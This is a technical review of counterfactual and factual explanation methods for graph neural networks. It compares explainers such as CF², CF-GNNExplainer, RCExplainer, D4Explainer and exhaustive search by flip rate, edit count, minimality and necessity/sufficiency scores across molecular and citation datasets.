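CLEAR's rank on AIDS and CF²'s rank on MUTAG mean little. On AIDS, CLEAR flips the prediction for seven more molecules per hundred than RCExplainer does, but it makes about 165 times as many edits. A molecule with 16 atoms, the average for this dataset, has only 120 pairs of atoms, so either CLEAR succeeded mainly on larger molecules or the count includes each edge twice. Kosan and colleagues think CLEAR makes far too many edits for practical use.

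CF² flipped 10% of the MUTAG test molecules, or about two of the 19. RCExplainer flipped 60% with an average of 1.10 deletions, so at most about a tenth of its flips took more than one deletion. It therefore flipped at least about 54% of the molecules with a single deletion, more than CF² flipped with any number. RCExplainer is ahead whatever the limit on deletions, and CF² looks Pareto-optimal only because its average size leaves out the molecules it failed to flip.

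An explainer can also be Pareto-optimal because the other explainers perform poorly. No other explainer matches RCExplainer on Proteins, even though it flips only 4% of the predictions. Its average explanation size is close to 1 on every dataset, which suggests that it flips graphs that are one deletion away from another class and rarely those that need more. Kosan and colleagues consider RCExplainer the best method they tested, but they count its failure on about 90% of the AIDS molecules as a serious weakness.

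Kosan and colleagues compared CF-GNNExplainer with CF² for node classification on three artificial graphs. CF-GNNExplainer dominated on two. On Tree-Grid, for example, it flipped 91% of the predictions with 1.4 deletions, while CF² flipped 1% with 7. On BA-Shapes, CF² flipped 75% with 4.2 deletions and CF-GNNExplainer 63% with 1.4, so both are Pareto-optimal, although they write that CF-GNNExplainer is consistently better. The 75% figure is doubtful because its stated standard deviation is 0.88, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1.

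### Methods that can also add edges

Some predictions can't flip through deletions alone. If a model calls a molecule mutagenic only when it finds a nitro group, then no deletion will create one in a molecule that lacks it. Villia and colleagues, in their comparative study, tested four explainers that can also add edges:

- **D4Explainer** trains a diffusion model. The training adds random noise to the edges, and a network learns to remove it, with an extra reward for graphs that get a different prediction. The explainer generates several counterfactuals per input, so it has a good chance of a flip, but the first one is often far from the original. On BBBP, the brain-entry dataset, its first success took 19 edits on average, almost twice as many as its best.
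- **RSGG-CE** trains two networks against each other. One turns graphs of the original class into imitations of the target class, and the other tries to tell the imitations from real graphs. The explainer then samples edges according to the probabilities it has learned.
- **GIST** works backwards, from beyond the decision boundary towards the input. It borrows the idea of style transfer from image processing and applies it to a graph's spectrum, a numerical summary of its overall structure. Changing the overall structure affects many edges at once, which probably explains why GIST needed 26 to 32 edits on average, more than the average graph has edges, on every dataset.
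- **GCFExplainer** looks for counterfactual graphs that serve many inputs at once. It explores edited graphs by random walks. A counterfactual that has to suit many molecules will usually be further from any one of them than a counterfactual made for that molecule alone.

The study also included the deletion-only CF² and a baseline called "Random". Despite its name, this baseline is a bounded exhaustive search. It tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction flips or the time runs out. These are the results on BBBP:

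| Method | Flipped | Average edits | Minimality | Training time (s) | Time per molecule (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 65% | 1.57 | 1.00 | None | 43.4 |
| CF² | 22% | 2.05 | 0.89 | 618 | 1.6 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.67 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.49 | 0.73 | 19,360 | 6.9 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.82 | 0.67 | 4,530 | 11.4 |
| GIST | 38% | 27.95 | 0.70 | 209 | 0.1 |

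The exhaustive search flips more predictions with fewer edits than CF², RSGG-CE and GIST, so it dominates all three. D4Explainer and GCFExplainer flip more predictions than the search but need much larger edits, so they and the search are all Pareto-optimal.

Without the baseline, the published methods would look much better. CF² would have the smallest explanations, RSGG-CE would be a compromise between CF² and D4Explainer, and only GIST would be ruled out. A benchmark that omits such a simple search can therefore present a method as a reasonable trade-off when trying a few edits at a time would produce more flips with fewer edits.

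The same three methods are Pareto-optimal on the other two real datasets, Graph-Twitter and Graph-SST5, whose graphs are built from sentences. The four artificial datasets contain a planted pattern, such as a ring of five nodes, that determines the class. The exhaustive search dominates every other method on one of them and ties with D4Explainer at one edit per graph on another. CF², RSGG-CE and GIST are not Pareto-optimal on any of the seven datasets.

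On the remaining two datasets, BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs, GCFExplainer flipped every graph with an average of exactly 1 edit, while the exhaustive search averaged 1.27 and 1.24. If one edit is always enough, a search that tried all one-edit changes first would also have averaged 1. Either the search used a different order or the two methods count edits differently, so the search's averages may not be the smallest possible.

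### What the search costs

An average BBBP molecule has 24 atoms and 25 bonds, which leaves 251 places for a new bond. Up to two deletions and two additions can be combined in about 10 million ways, although only about 38,000 of these use one or two edits. A molecule twice as large has about 740 million combinations. The search timed out on some real graphs because of this growth, so its 35% failure rate on BBBP doesn't show that the molecules it failed on have no small counterfactual.

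For a dataset of this size, though, the search takes less time overall than D4Explainer, the most successful explainer made for single inputs. The search takes 43 seconds per molecule, or about two and a half hours for the 205 test molecules. D4Explainer needs more than five hours of training before it can explain any molecule, and at these rates it becomes faster overall only after about 530 molecules. On Graph-SST5, its training took almost 31 hours.

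RSGG-CE is the fastest overall, with just over a second of training. GIST explains a molecule faster once trained, but its training took almost seven hours on Graph-SST5. For CF² and GCFExplainer, the two time columns seem to include the same time, so adding them would probably count it twice. Dividing the first column by the second gives about 398 molecules for both methods, so the time per molecule is probably the total time divided by the number of molecules.

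### What the minimality scores measure

An explainer may make more edits than the flip requires. To detect this, Villia and colleagues apply each smaller subset of a counterfactual's edits to the original graph and compute the share of subsets that leave the prediction unchanged. A score of 1 means that only the full set flips the prediction. The exhaustive search scores 1 on every dataset because it tries small sets before large ones.

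The score barely penalizes useless edits. Suppose a counterfactual has ten edits, of which three must occur together to flip the prediction and seven have no effect. A subset flips the prediction only if it contains all three necessary edits, which is true of one subset in eight, so the score is about 0.875. With $c$ necessary edits, the score is about $1 - 2^{-c}$, almost regardless of the number of useless ones. If one edit out of ten flipped the prediction by itself, the score would be only about 0.5, even though this counterfactual has just two more useless edits than the first.

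High minimality doesn't imply a small explanation either. RSGG-CE scored 0.99 on BBBP, although it averaged about three times as many edits as the exhaustive search. As with abductive explanations, a set can contain nothing superfluous even when a different, smaller set would also have worked. On the four artificial datasets, RSGG-CE's scores fell to 0.44–0.74 and CF²'s to 0.29–0.44.

The size column reports only the best counterfactual for each input, while minimality is averaged over all counterfactuals. D4Explainer's minimality of 0.73 therefore includes counterfactuals that a user who took only the best would not see.

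### A new point between the extremes

Villia and colleagues also built an explainer called DR-CFGNN. It first uses SubgraphX to find a factual explanation and deletes a few of its edges to weaken support for the original prediction. A second network, trained to predict missing edges in graphs of the target class, then proposes edges to add. DR-CFGNN samples combinations of deletions and additions, checks each with the GNN, and ranks those that flip the prediction by their size and by how much they lower the original class's probability.

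On BBBP, it flipped 81% of the predictions with 3 edits on average. This is a new Pareto-optimal point, with many more flips than the exhaustive search and far fewer edits than D4Explainer. It is probably the best option on this dataset for someone who wants short explanations of most predictions.

However, the whole procedure is slower than the exhaustive search. The main table of running times lists 6 seconds per molecule, but that excludes SubgraphX, which takes another 55. On the other six datasets, the exhaustive search flips at least as many predictions as every version of DR-CFGNN, with fewer edits.

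Villia and colleagues' best argument for their method on those datasets is that its edits more often touch the relevant part of the graph. On the artificial graphs, where the planted pattern decides the class, 86% to 98% of DR-CFGNN's edits touched the pattern, compared with 24% to 65% for the exhaustive search. Flip rate and size don't measure this difference, because an edit in an irrelevant part of the graph counts as a success if it changes the model's prediction.

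### Node classification

For single nodes, the comparative study found almost the reverse of its results for whole graphs. The simplest method, CF-GNNExplainer, did best, even though it can only delete edges:

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100%, 1.10 edits | 69%, 22.85 | 53%, 34.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39%, 1.00 | 35%, 4.65 | 100%, 1.33 |
| Cora | 100%, 2.73 | 4%, 1.20 | No result |
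| PubMed | 100%, 2.26 | 88%, 6.61 | No result |

CF-GNNExplainer dominates the other two explainers on BA-Shapes and dominates CF² on PubMed. CF² is Pareto-optimal on Cora but flips only 4% of the predictions. Additions clearly help only on Tree-Cycles, where D4Explainer flips every prediction with a third of an edit more. A node's prediction depends on a small neighbourhood, so there are fewer edges to search, and removing one or two can change a large part of the model's input. Node predictions were also easier to flip in Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, and they suggest the smaller search space as a possible reason.

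The two studies' results differ considerably. On BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 63% of predictions in the 2023 study and 100% in the 2026 study, while CF² made 4 deletions in the first and almost 23 in the second. They used the same dataset, but with separately trained models and their own settings.

The minimality scores for nodes also need caution. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.5 on Tree-Cycles, although each of its explanations there was a single deletion and so could not be made smaller. The calculation probably counted the full set of edits as one of its own subsets, which would give even a perfect single edit a score of 0.5. The exhaustive search, however, scored 1 for such edits on whole graphs.

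### Deletion-only methods in 2026

Newer methods have improved on deletion mainly by changing what counts as one edit. *RACE* deletes whole types of edge, such as shared authorship or citation. It tries every combination of types, starting with the smallest, and stops at the first combination size that flips the prediction. It then restores the deleted edges one at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped. If no combination works, it marks the node and uses the edges that CF² selects.

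That fallback helps explain why RACE dominates CF², since RACE can hardly flip fewer predictions than CF². RACE does not dominate CF-GNNExplainer. On ACM, a network of research papers, RACE flipped 22.4% of predictions and deleted an average of 17.6% of the edges in a node's neighbourhood, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped 21.6% and deleted 15.9%. RACE also flipped slightly more predictions and deleted slightly more edges on the other two datasets, so both methods are Pareto-optimal. NSEG is also Pareto-optimal because it deleted the smallest share of edges on all three datasets, though it flipped almost no predictions.

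Deleting whole edge types flipped only 17% to 34% of predictions, and success depended heavily on the model's confidence. RACE flipped 69% of predictions for the tenth of ACM nodes with the smallest margin between the top two classes, but only 1.5% for the tenth with the largest margin.

The same paper includes a rare check against the true minimum. In 120 small artificial cases, the researchers tried every set of deletions and compared the smallest successful set with the one found by restoring edges one at a time. A counterfactual existed in 107 cases. The restoration method found a set of the minimum size in 102 of them and a set one edge larger in the other five. This is good evidence for the method on small neighbourhoods, but the check isn't possible on large ones.

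Veglianti and colleagues apply CF-GNNExplainer's approach to hypergraphs, in which one hyperedge can join any number of nodes, such as a paper's co-authors. One version removes a node from selected hyperedges, and the other deletes whole hyperedges. They also turned each hypergraph into an ordinary graph and ran CF-GNNExplainer on it. Both versions dominated CF-GNNExplainer on six of the eight datasets where it could run. On Cora, for example, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 28% of predictions with 22 deletions, while deleting hyperedges flipped 91% with 1.6.

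Veglianti and colleagues conclude that their method does better on both success and size, but this doesn't hold on the Zoo and Mushroom datasets. On Mushroom, CF-GNNExplainer flipped far fewer predictions but needed 1.2 deletions per flip, compared with 2.6 node removals and 22.8 hyperedge deletions.

Edits to the hypergraph and the ordinary graph aren't equivalent either. A hyperedge in Mushroom joins 136 nodes on average, so deleting one removes about as many connections as 136 deletions in the ordinary graph. Counting this deletion as one edit is sensible if a reader understands the hyperedge as one fact, but it makes the explanation look much smaller than the change to the model's input.

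Exhaustive search is also an option on Mushroom, where every node belongs to exactly five hyperedges, so there are only 32 ways to keep or remove its memberships. Veglianti and colleagues acknowledge that trying every combination is more efficient than their optimisation when a node has few memberships.

### How additions move the frontier

Allowing additions keeps every deletion-only counterfactual available, so the smallest counterfactual can't get larger, and any prediction that could be flipped before still can be. However, an approximate explainer can perform worse because the search space is larger. For an average BBBP molecule, the number of possible single edits rises from 25 to 276, and the number of pairs of edits from 300 to almost 38,000.

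CF-GNNExplainer's mask can't learn to add edges because it multiplies the adjacency matrix, where a missing edge is a zero. The product stays zero whatever value the mask takes, so the mask gets no signal to change. De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, avoid this problem with XPlore, which learns the adjacency matrix directly, so any entry can rise or fall. XPlore can also change node features.

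They tested a version with edge edits but no feature changes, which makes for a fairly direct comparison with CF-GNNExplainer. The table gives the flip rates on six of their 14 datasets:

| Dataset | Deletions only | Deletions and additions | With feature changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCR | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| BZR | 19.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| BBBP | 22.3% | 38.9% | 79.8% |
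| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

TCR is an artificial dataset of trees and cycles. Deleting an edge can break a cycle but never create one, which is consistent with deletions alone flipping half of the graphs and additions flipping nearly all the rest. On PROTEINS and AIDS, additions made almost no difference, and most of the improvement came from changing features. A count of edge edits leaves out feature changes, so a size score for XPlore has to include them to allow comparison with the other methods.

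XPlore has higher flip rates, but De Sanctis and colleagues report that it also generally ends up far from the original graph in edit distance, and their published formulas suggest why. The search starts each missing edge at zero plus a little random noise and treats any value of zero or more as a present edge, so about half of the missing edges would be present from the start. For an average BBBP molecule, that is roughly 125 new bonds before the first search step. Much of the gain in flips could come from this starting point rather than from well-chosen additions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

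Villia and colleagues' results on BBBP show more clearly that additions can help short explanations flip predictions. Their exhaustive search flipped 65% of predictions with at most four edits, about three times as many as CF² flipped by deleting. Part of that gap exists because CF² missed deletions that would have worked, and an exhaustive search limited to deletions would show how much. Among the trained methods, additions have mostly extended the frontier towards more flips at 8 to 18 edits. The main exception is DR-CFGNN, with 3 edits on BBBP.

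Even these results vary between experiments. D4Explainer flipped 90% of the BBBP predictions in Villia and colleagues' study but only 21% in De Sanctis and colleagues' study, where it did slightly worse than deletion alone. In both studies, the researchers trained their own GNNs and used their own settings for each explainer. A frontier drawn from points in different papers could therefore reflect differences in models and settings more than differences between explainers.

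## Explanations that must pass both tests, and how to choose among them

Deleting one bond can flip a prediction, but that bond alone rarely produces the prediction. A subgraph can also preserve a prediction even when the rest of the graph is enough to produce it. Some explainers therefore look for a single subgraph that passes both tests. The model must make the same prediction from the subgraph alone and a different one from the rest of the graph. Such a subgraph is at least as large as the smallest one that passes either test alone, so it usually includes some extra edges.

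### The CF² objective

Tan and colleagues' explainer, CF², learns a mask $M$ over the edges and a mask $F$ over the node features by minimising

$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \lVert F \rVert_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big)$$

The first two terms add up the mask values, so they penalise size. The losses $L_f$ and $L_c$ measure how far the explanation is from passing the factual and the counterfactual test. Write $p$ for the probability of the original class and $q$ for that of the most probable other class. The losses are

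$$L_f = \max(0,\ 0.5 + q_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{kept}}), \qquad L_c = \max(0,\ 0.5 + p_{\text{rest}} - q_{\text{rest}})$$

The 0.5 is a safety margin. With two classes, $L_f$ reaches zero only when the model assigns the original class a probability of at least 0.75 on the kept part, and $L_c$ only when it assigns that class at most 0.25 on the rest. If the probability on the kept part is 0.6, the prediction is already preserved, but $L_f$ is still 0.3, so the optimization continues to reduce it. Once both losses are zero, the size penalty alone shrinks the masks until one of the losses rises above zero again. CF² then keeps every edge with a mask value above 0.5.

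The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the two tests count relative to explanation size. On Mutag₀, a selected set of 2,301 molecules in which nitrobenzene and mutagenicity always occur together, Tan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000 and $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gives weights of 600 on $L_f$ and 400 on $L_c$. If an edge at full strength adds 1 to the size penalty, including it is worthwhile once it lowers $L_f$ by more than 1/600. On NCI1, the lung cancer dataset, $\lambda$ was only 20, so an edge had to lower $L_f$ by more than 1/12.

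Tan and colleagues chose these values to bring the size penalty and the losses to a similar scale on each dataset. As they note, CF² needs no preset explanation size, unlike GNNExplainer, but $\lambda$ largely takes over the role of controlling size, and its value is harder to interpret. For example, the explanations were larger on NCI1 than on Mutag₀, although $\lambda$ was fifty times smaller on NCI1.

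The other weight, $\alpha$, divides the effort between the two tests. At 1, CF² is purely factual, and at 0 it is purely counterfactual.

### How much of the gap is size

The 2022 experiments show most clearly how the two aims diverge, because they report sufficiency, necessity and size for every method. Explanation size was preset for GNNExplainer and GEM, while CF-GNNExplainer and CF² set their own. BA-Shapes is an artificial graph with house-shaped patterns of six edges.

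| Explainer | Mutag₀: necessity | Sufficiency | Edges | BA-Shapes: necessity | Sufficiency | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15 | 72.2% | 45.6% | 6 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 | 75.3% | 41.1% | 5.8 |
| GEM | 83.0% | 76.4% | 15 | 61.4% | 52.3% | 6 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 14.95 | 76.7% | 68.2% | 6.2 |

On Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer preserved far fewer predictions than GNNExplainer, but it also returned about half as many edges (8 versus 15). The gap in sufficiency was 90 percentage points there and less than 5 on BA-Shapes, where the two methods' explanations were almost the same size. This suggests that much of the gap on Mutag₀ comes from the difference in explanation size, although other differences between the datasets may also contribute. Testing the top 15 edges in CF-GNNExplainer's ranking on Mutag₀ would show how much of the gap is due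 to size.

On Mutag₀, CF² scores 26 points higher than GNNExplainer on necessity. Average explanation size can't account for this lead, because it is practically equal for the two methods. CF² does have the advantage of choosing a different size for each molecule, whereas GNNExplainer had to return 15 edges every time. Using more edges also doesn't always preserve more predictions. On Tree-Cycles, an artificial graph of trees and rings, GEM preserved 30% of predictions with six edges, while CF-GNNExplainer preserved 32% with an average of 3.4.

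On Mutag₀, CF² explanations had about seven more edges than those from CF-GNNExplainer. The larger explanations raised sufficiency from 7.5% to 100% but necessity by only one percentage point, so the extra edges add almost nothing for someone who wants to know what would change the prediction.

CF²'s lead is less clear elsewhere. On CiteSeer, it beat GNNExplainer on both tests with 3.2 edges instead of 5, so it dominates. On NCI1, it scored 8 points higher on necessity and less than 2 points higher on sufficiency, but it used 17.7 edges instead of 15. In the CiteSeer experiment on node features, GNNExplainer preserved more predictions (99.5% against 95.0%) with slightly fewer features, while CF² scored 3 points higher on necessity, so neither dominates.

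### The dispute over α

Tan and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on BA-Shapes and Mutag₀ and found that every mixture of the two aims gave better explanations than either aim alone ($\alpha = 0$ or $1$). The exact value between 0 and 1 mattered little.

Kosan and colleagues later set $\alpha$ to 0 for their counterfactual comparison in GNNX-BENCH, expecting better counterfactuals than with the original paper's 0.6. But CF² did worse than CF-GNNExplainer, reversing the earlier ranking. They argue that this happened because the size penalty dominates the objective and leaves $\alpha$ with little influence.

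Both studies compared CF² with CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Each cell gives the share of predictions flipped and the average number of deletions:

| Dataset and explainer | Tan and colleagues | Kosan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, CF² | 76.7%, 6.2 | 75%, 4.2 |
| BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer | 75.3%, 5.8 | 63%, 1.4 |
| Tree-Cycles, CF² | 100%, 5.8 | 24%, 4.6 |
| Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer | 100%, 3.4 | 50%, 1.0 |

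CF-GNNExplainer has no $\alpha$, yet its flip rate on Tree-Cycles fell by half. At least part of CF²'s fall must therefore come from something other than $\alpha$, such as the model being explained. The GNN for Tree-Cycles was 98% accurate in the first study and 91% in the second.

A dominant size penalty can explain why changing $\alpha$ made little difference, but not why counterfactuals would get worse. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0 raises the weight on $L_c$ from $0.4\lambda$ to $\lambda$, which should strengthen it relative to the size penalty. The factual loss may have been helping indirectly. It favors keeping more edges in the explanation, and removing more edges tends to flip more predictions. Kosan and colleagues found this pattern on six datasets when they removed between one and ten edges. If the size penalty is strong, dropping the factual loss could leave masks too small to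 flip any predictions.

One could test this by holding $\alpha$ at 0 and raising $\lambda$, which should raise the flip rate if the size penalty is the problem. Until someone runs this test, the GNNX-BENCH results are weak evidence about how well CF² can find counterfactuals, because they depend on a balance between strength and size that may have been wrong for the task.

### One score for both tests

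To rank explainers, Tan and colleagues combine necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) into their harmonic mean:

$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. CF-GNNExplainer's 96.3% and 7.5% on Mutag₀ give an $F_{NS}$ of 13.9%, whereas their ordinary average would be 52%. To support the score, Tan and colleagues show that on three datasets it ranks the four explainers in the same order as their overlap with known correct patterns does. However, this comparison covers only four methods, and the explanation size was preset for only two of them.

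The characterization score of Amara and colleagues generalises $F_{NS}$ by adding weights. If $w$ is the weight on necessity, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{PN} + \dfrac{1-w}{PS}}$$

and $w = 0.5$ gives $F_{NS}$ again. Here are three invented explainers with the same $F_{NS}$:

| Explainer | Sufficiency | Necessity | Edges | $F_{NS}$ | Score with $w = 0.8$ | Share passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
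| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.67 |

A reliably shows evidence that supports a prediction, B reliably shows what would change it, and C is mediocre at both. A reader who saw only $F_{NS}$ would think the three were interchangeable. Changing the weight puts B first, but the choice of weight is a judgement about what the user needs, and readers can't see that judgement in the score.

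Neither score includes size, so an explainer that returned the whole graph could get a perfect $F_{NS}$.

Reporting only a single score also makes a mistake harder to notice. In the CiteSeer feature experiment, the paper prints an $F_{NS}$ of 72.8% for GNNExplainer, but the method's necessity of 71.6% and sufficiency of 99.5% give 83.3%. CF² scored 83.6%, so its lead is 0.3 points, not the apparent 11. Readers can check this only because the paper also prints the two components.

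### What GraphFramEx found

Amara and colleagues used the characterization score, with equal weights, to compare twelve explainers for node classification on ten real datasets, keeping only the top ten edges of each explanation. Saliency, which takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the node features, had the best average score and the best trade-off between score and computing time. Occlusion, which deletes one edge at a time and measures the change in the output, did best at explaining the model's own predictions with definite edges, but it took about 10,000 times as long.

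The separate scores are more informative than the ranking. Most of the twelve methods were good at preserving predictions, but only Saliency, Occlusion and Distance scored above 0.6 on necessity in any setting. Saliency was the best at finding necessary edges, while Occlusion, PageRank and the gradient-based Grad-CAM were better at finding sufficient ones.

Distance is a surprising member of that list because it ranks edges only by how close they are to the node being classified, without using the model. Removing the ten nearest edges may cut a node off from most of its neighbourhood, which can change the prediction whatever the model has learned. A high necessity score at ten edges is therefore not always a sign that an explainer has identified the evidence the model uses.

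The ranking of explainers also changed with the application. Amara and colleagues tested them on a graph of eBay transactions that links two purchases if they share, for example, a payment token or a shipping address. About 1.5% of the transactions were fraudulent. GNNExplainer performed by far the best on this graph, and its explanations were necessary as well as sufficient. Amara and colleagues attribute this to GNNExplainer scoring edges and node features separately, since both carry information about fraud.

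### Counting the explanations that pass both

Necessity and sufficiency are averages over the test set, so high values for both don't show that the same explanations passed both tests. If half of the explanations pass each test, anywhere from 0 to 50% could pass both.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, make this joint probability the goal of their explainer, NSEG. They show that it is at least

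$$\max(0,\ PN + PS - 1)$$

The same formula works for shares of a test set. Adding PN and PS double-counts the explanations that pass both tests and leaves out those that fail both, so subtracting 1 gives the share that pass both minus the share that fail both. If no explanation fails both tests, the formula gives the exact share that pass both. That share can't exceed the smaller of PN and PS.

These limits can be calculated from Tan and colleagues' results. On Mutag₀, exactly 97.4% of CF²'s explanations pass both tests, because all of them are sufficient. For GNNExplainer, the share is between 69.2% and 71.8%, and for CF-GNNExplainer it is at most 7.5%. On BA-Shapes, the share for CF² is between 45.0% and 68.2%, although its $F_{NS}$ is 72.1%. The harmonic mean of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so $F_{NS}$ is never below the share that pass both tests. An evaluator with the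 result for each input could count the explanations that pass both.

Cai and colleagues criticise CF² for trading necessity against sufficiency by means of a hand-set weight. NSEG avoids $\alpha$ by maximising the lower bound. For explanations made only of edges, that amounts to maximising

$$p_{\text{kept}} - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{rest}}]$$

Here the second term is the average probability of the original class over randomly varied versions of the rest of the graph. CF² checks only one version, with exactly the explanation removed. Averaging over several should make the result depend less on how the model reacts to one unusual graph.

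But the difference between these two probabilities is still a weighted sum, with equal weight on the two aims. Equal weighting is also a choice, even if it follows from the bound. NSEG's full objective adds a size penalty with a hand-set weight, and users still have to select edges from the mask using a threshold or a fixed number of edges. The method therefore removes one of CF²'s two trade-offs and keeps the other. Cai and colleagues report that NSEG gave the most necessary and sufficient explanations in their tests, but it flipped almost no predictions in the *RACE* experiments.

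### Pareto-efficient explanations and what people accept

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, don't combine the aims into one objective. They explain the prediction for a node with a small connected subgraph $G_i$ that has no cycles and at most $C$ nodes. They then remove part of that subgraph to get a counterfactual $\tilde{G}_i$. The pair gets two scores:

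- **Simulatability** measures how closely the class probabilities on $G_i$ match those on the full graph. Liu and colleagues use a symmetric form of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with a minus sign. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches score below 0.
- **Counterfactual relevance** is the change in that score when part of $G_i$ is removed, divided by the size of the removed part. If removing a part of size 2 lowers the score from −0.05 to −0.95, the relevance is 0.45.

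Counterfactual relevance is a weaker test than necessity. It removes a part only from the explanation, not from the full graph, so the rest of the graph could still support the prediction. It also doesn't require the predicted class to flip.

Liu and colleagues tested how the two scores affect readers by showing ten people explanations for five papers in Cora, a citation network. Each paper had one explanation of high simulatability and one of low simulatability, and each explanation came with two counterfactuals, one of high relevance and one of low. The participants rated all ten cases on a five-point scale. They accepted explanations of high simulatability much more readily, and high counterfactual relevance raised acceptance of these further. When simulatability was low, responses were mixed, and people also found the proposed cause less convincing.

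Liu and colleagues interpret this as a two-stage process, in which people first check quickly whether an explanation reproduces the prediction and only then think about causes. The study gives modest support for this idea, because it had only ten participants and five papers, and the 100 ratings were not independent, since each person gave ten. The acceptance question also came close to asking about simulatability directly. Participants saw the predicted probabilities for the full graph and the subgraph and had to say whether they would accept the second in place of the first, so it is unsurprising that they preferred subgraphs whose probabilities matched.

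The search lists every allowed subgraph around the node, ranks them separately on each score, and picks the one with the smallest sum of ranks. The winner is always Pareto-optimal, because a subgraph that dominated it would rank at least as high on both scores and higher on one, giving it a smaller sum. Using ranks also avoids the problem that the two scores have different ranges, which vary from node to node. One drawback is that the choice depends on the other candidates. Adding a subgraph that falls between two others on one score worsens the rank of only one of them, which can change the winner.

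With $C = 4$, the method beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on both scores on all nine datasets. On Cora, its simulatability was −0.05 and its relevance 0.47, compared with −0.21 and 0.23 for GNNExplainer. A method that picks edges by gradient had the highest relevance on some datasets, but was among the worst on simulatability on nearly all of them. The exhaustive search averaged at most 3 seconds per node on Cora and CiteSeer. It is practical only because the limit of four nodes is so small, since the number of subgraphs grows very quickly with $C$. Larger explanations had higher simulatability and lower relevance, so the size limit partly determines the balance between the two scores.

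### Why a weighted sum can miss good explanations

Liu and colleagues argue against a weighted sum of their two scores because the weight is hard to set, the scores have different ranges, and readers may reject an explanation that is poor on one score however good it is on the other. They also found that the Pareto front is non-convex, so a weighted sum can't reach some Pareto-optimal points, whatever the weight.

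The same problem affects size and sufficiency. Suppose that an explainer has three possible settings and that one scores them by sufficiency minus $\mu$ times the number of edges:

| Setting | Edges | Sufficiency | Score, $\mu = 0.03$ | $\mu = 0.05$ | $\mu = 0.06$ | $\mu = 0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | **0.38** | **0.32** |
| B | 6 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
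| C | 10 | 0.95 | **0.65** | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.05 |

All three settings are Pareto-optimal, but no value of $\mu$ makes B the best choice. B beats A only if $\mu$ is below 0.0375, because its four extra edges raise sufficiency by 0.15, and it beats C only if $\mu$ is above 0.075. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through a sufficiency of 0.725 at six edges.

A fixed limit on explanation size can select any Pareto-optimal setting. With a limit of six edges, for example, B is the best choice. Each Pareto-optimal setting is the best choice when the limit equals its own size, because no setting of that size or smaller has higher sufficiency.

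Dents of this kind are likely when edges matter only in combination. In the rule that needs three of five features, when the free features were on a tenth of the time, most of the gain in sufficiency came from the third feature. The explanation chosen by a weighted sum would therefore jump straight from empty to all three features. A nitro group could produce a similar curve because its bonds matter little individually.

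CF² has this limitation in both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. If a balanced explanation lies in a dent between a purely factual and a purely counterfactual one, no value of $\alpha$ makes it the minimum of the objective. CF² might still return it, since a step-by-step search can stop before it reaches the minimum, but the user couldn't rely on that.

A single budget doesn't show how much a slightly larger explanation would improve sufficiency. A user who asked for six edges in the example would not learn that four more would raise sufficiency from 0.65 to 0.95. It is better to run several budgets and look at the whole curve before choosing. The budget should also be a maximum rather than an exact number.

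### Choosing by purpose

For an **audit of a decision**, the explanation should contain the evidence behind the decision, so sufficiency comes first. A fraud investigator who saw only the link whose removal clears a transaction could miss the other links that made it suspicious. The auditor can set a minimum, such as 95% of predictions preserved, and use the smallest explanation size that reaches it. Among explainers that meet the minimum, the one with the highest necessity leaves the least supporting evidence outside its explanations. In Tan and colleagues' results on Mutag₀, that explainer is clearly CF².

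An auditor should not treat one sufficient explanation as proof that the model ignored everything else, because a second subgraph may support the same prediction and contain the link in question. The auditor should also check which decisions the evaluation covered. Amara and colleagues' eBay test included only frauds that the model had correctly identified, so it doesn't show how well GNNExplainer explains false alarms, which are the cases a wrongly accused customer would appeal.

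Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer for high-stakes uses because its results changed little between runs and under noise. Consistent explanations are useful in an audit, but they aren't necessarily relevant. Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used explainers were highly stable but poor at identifying the parts the model relied on. In one mutagenic molecule that Kosan and colleagues examined, RCExplainer's factual explanation was compact but meant nothing to a domain expert, while CF²'s overlapped most with the nitrobenzene structure.

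For **advice on how to change a decision**, sufficiency hardly matters. The user needs a change that flips the prediction and that someone can make. The evaluator should therefore decide which edits to permit and how many, then choose the explainer that flips the most predictions within those limits. Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer for whole graphs and CF-GNNExplainer for single nodes. For small graphs, later results from Villia and colleagues support trying an exhaustive search first.

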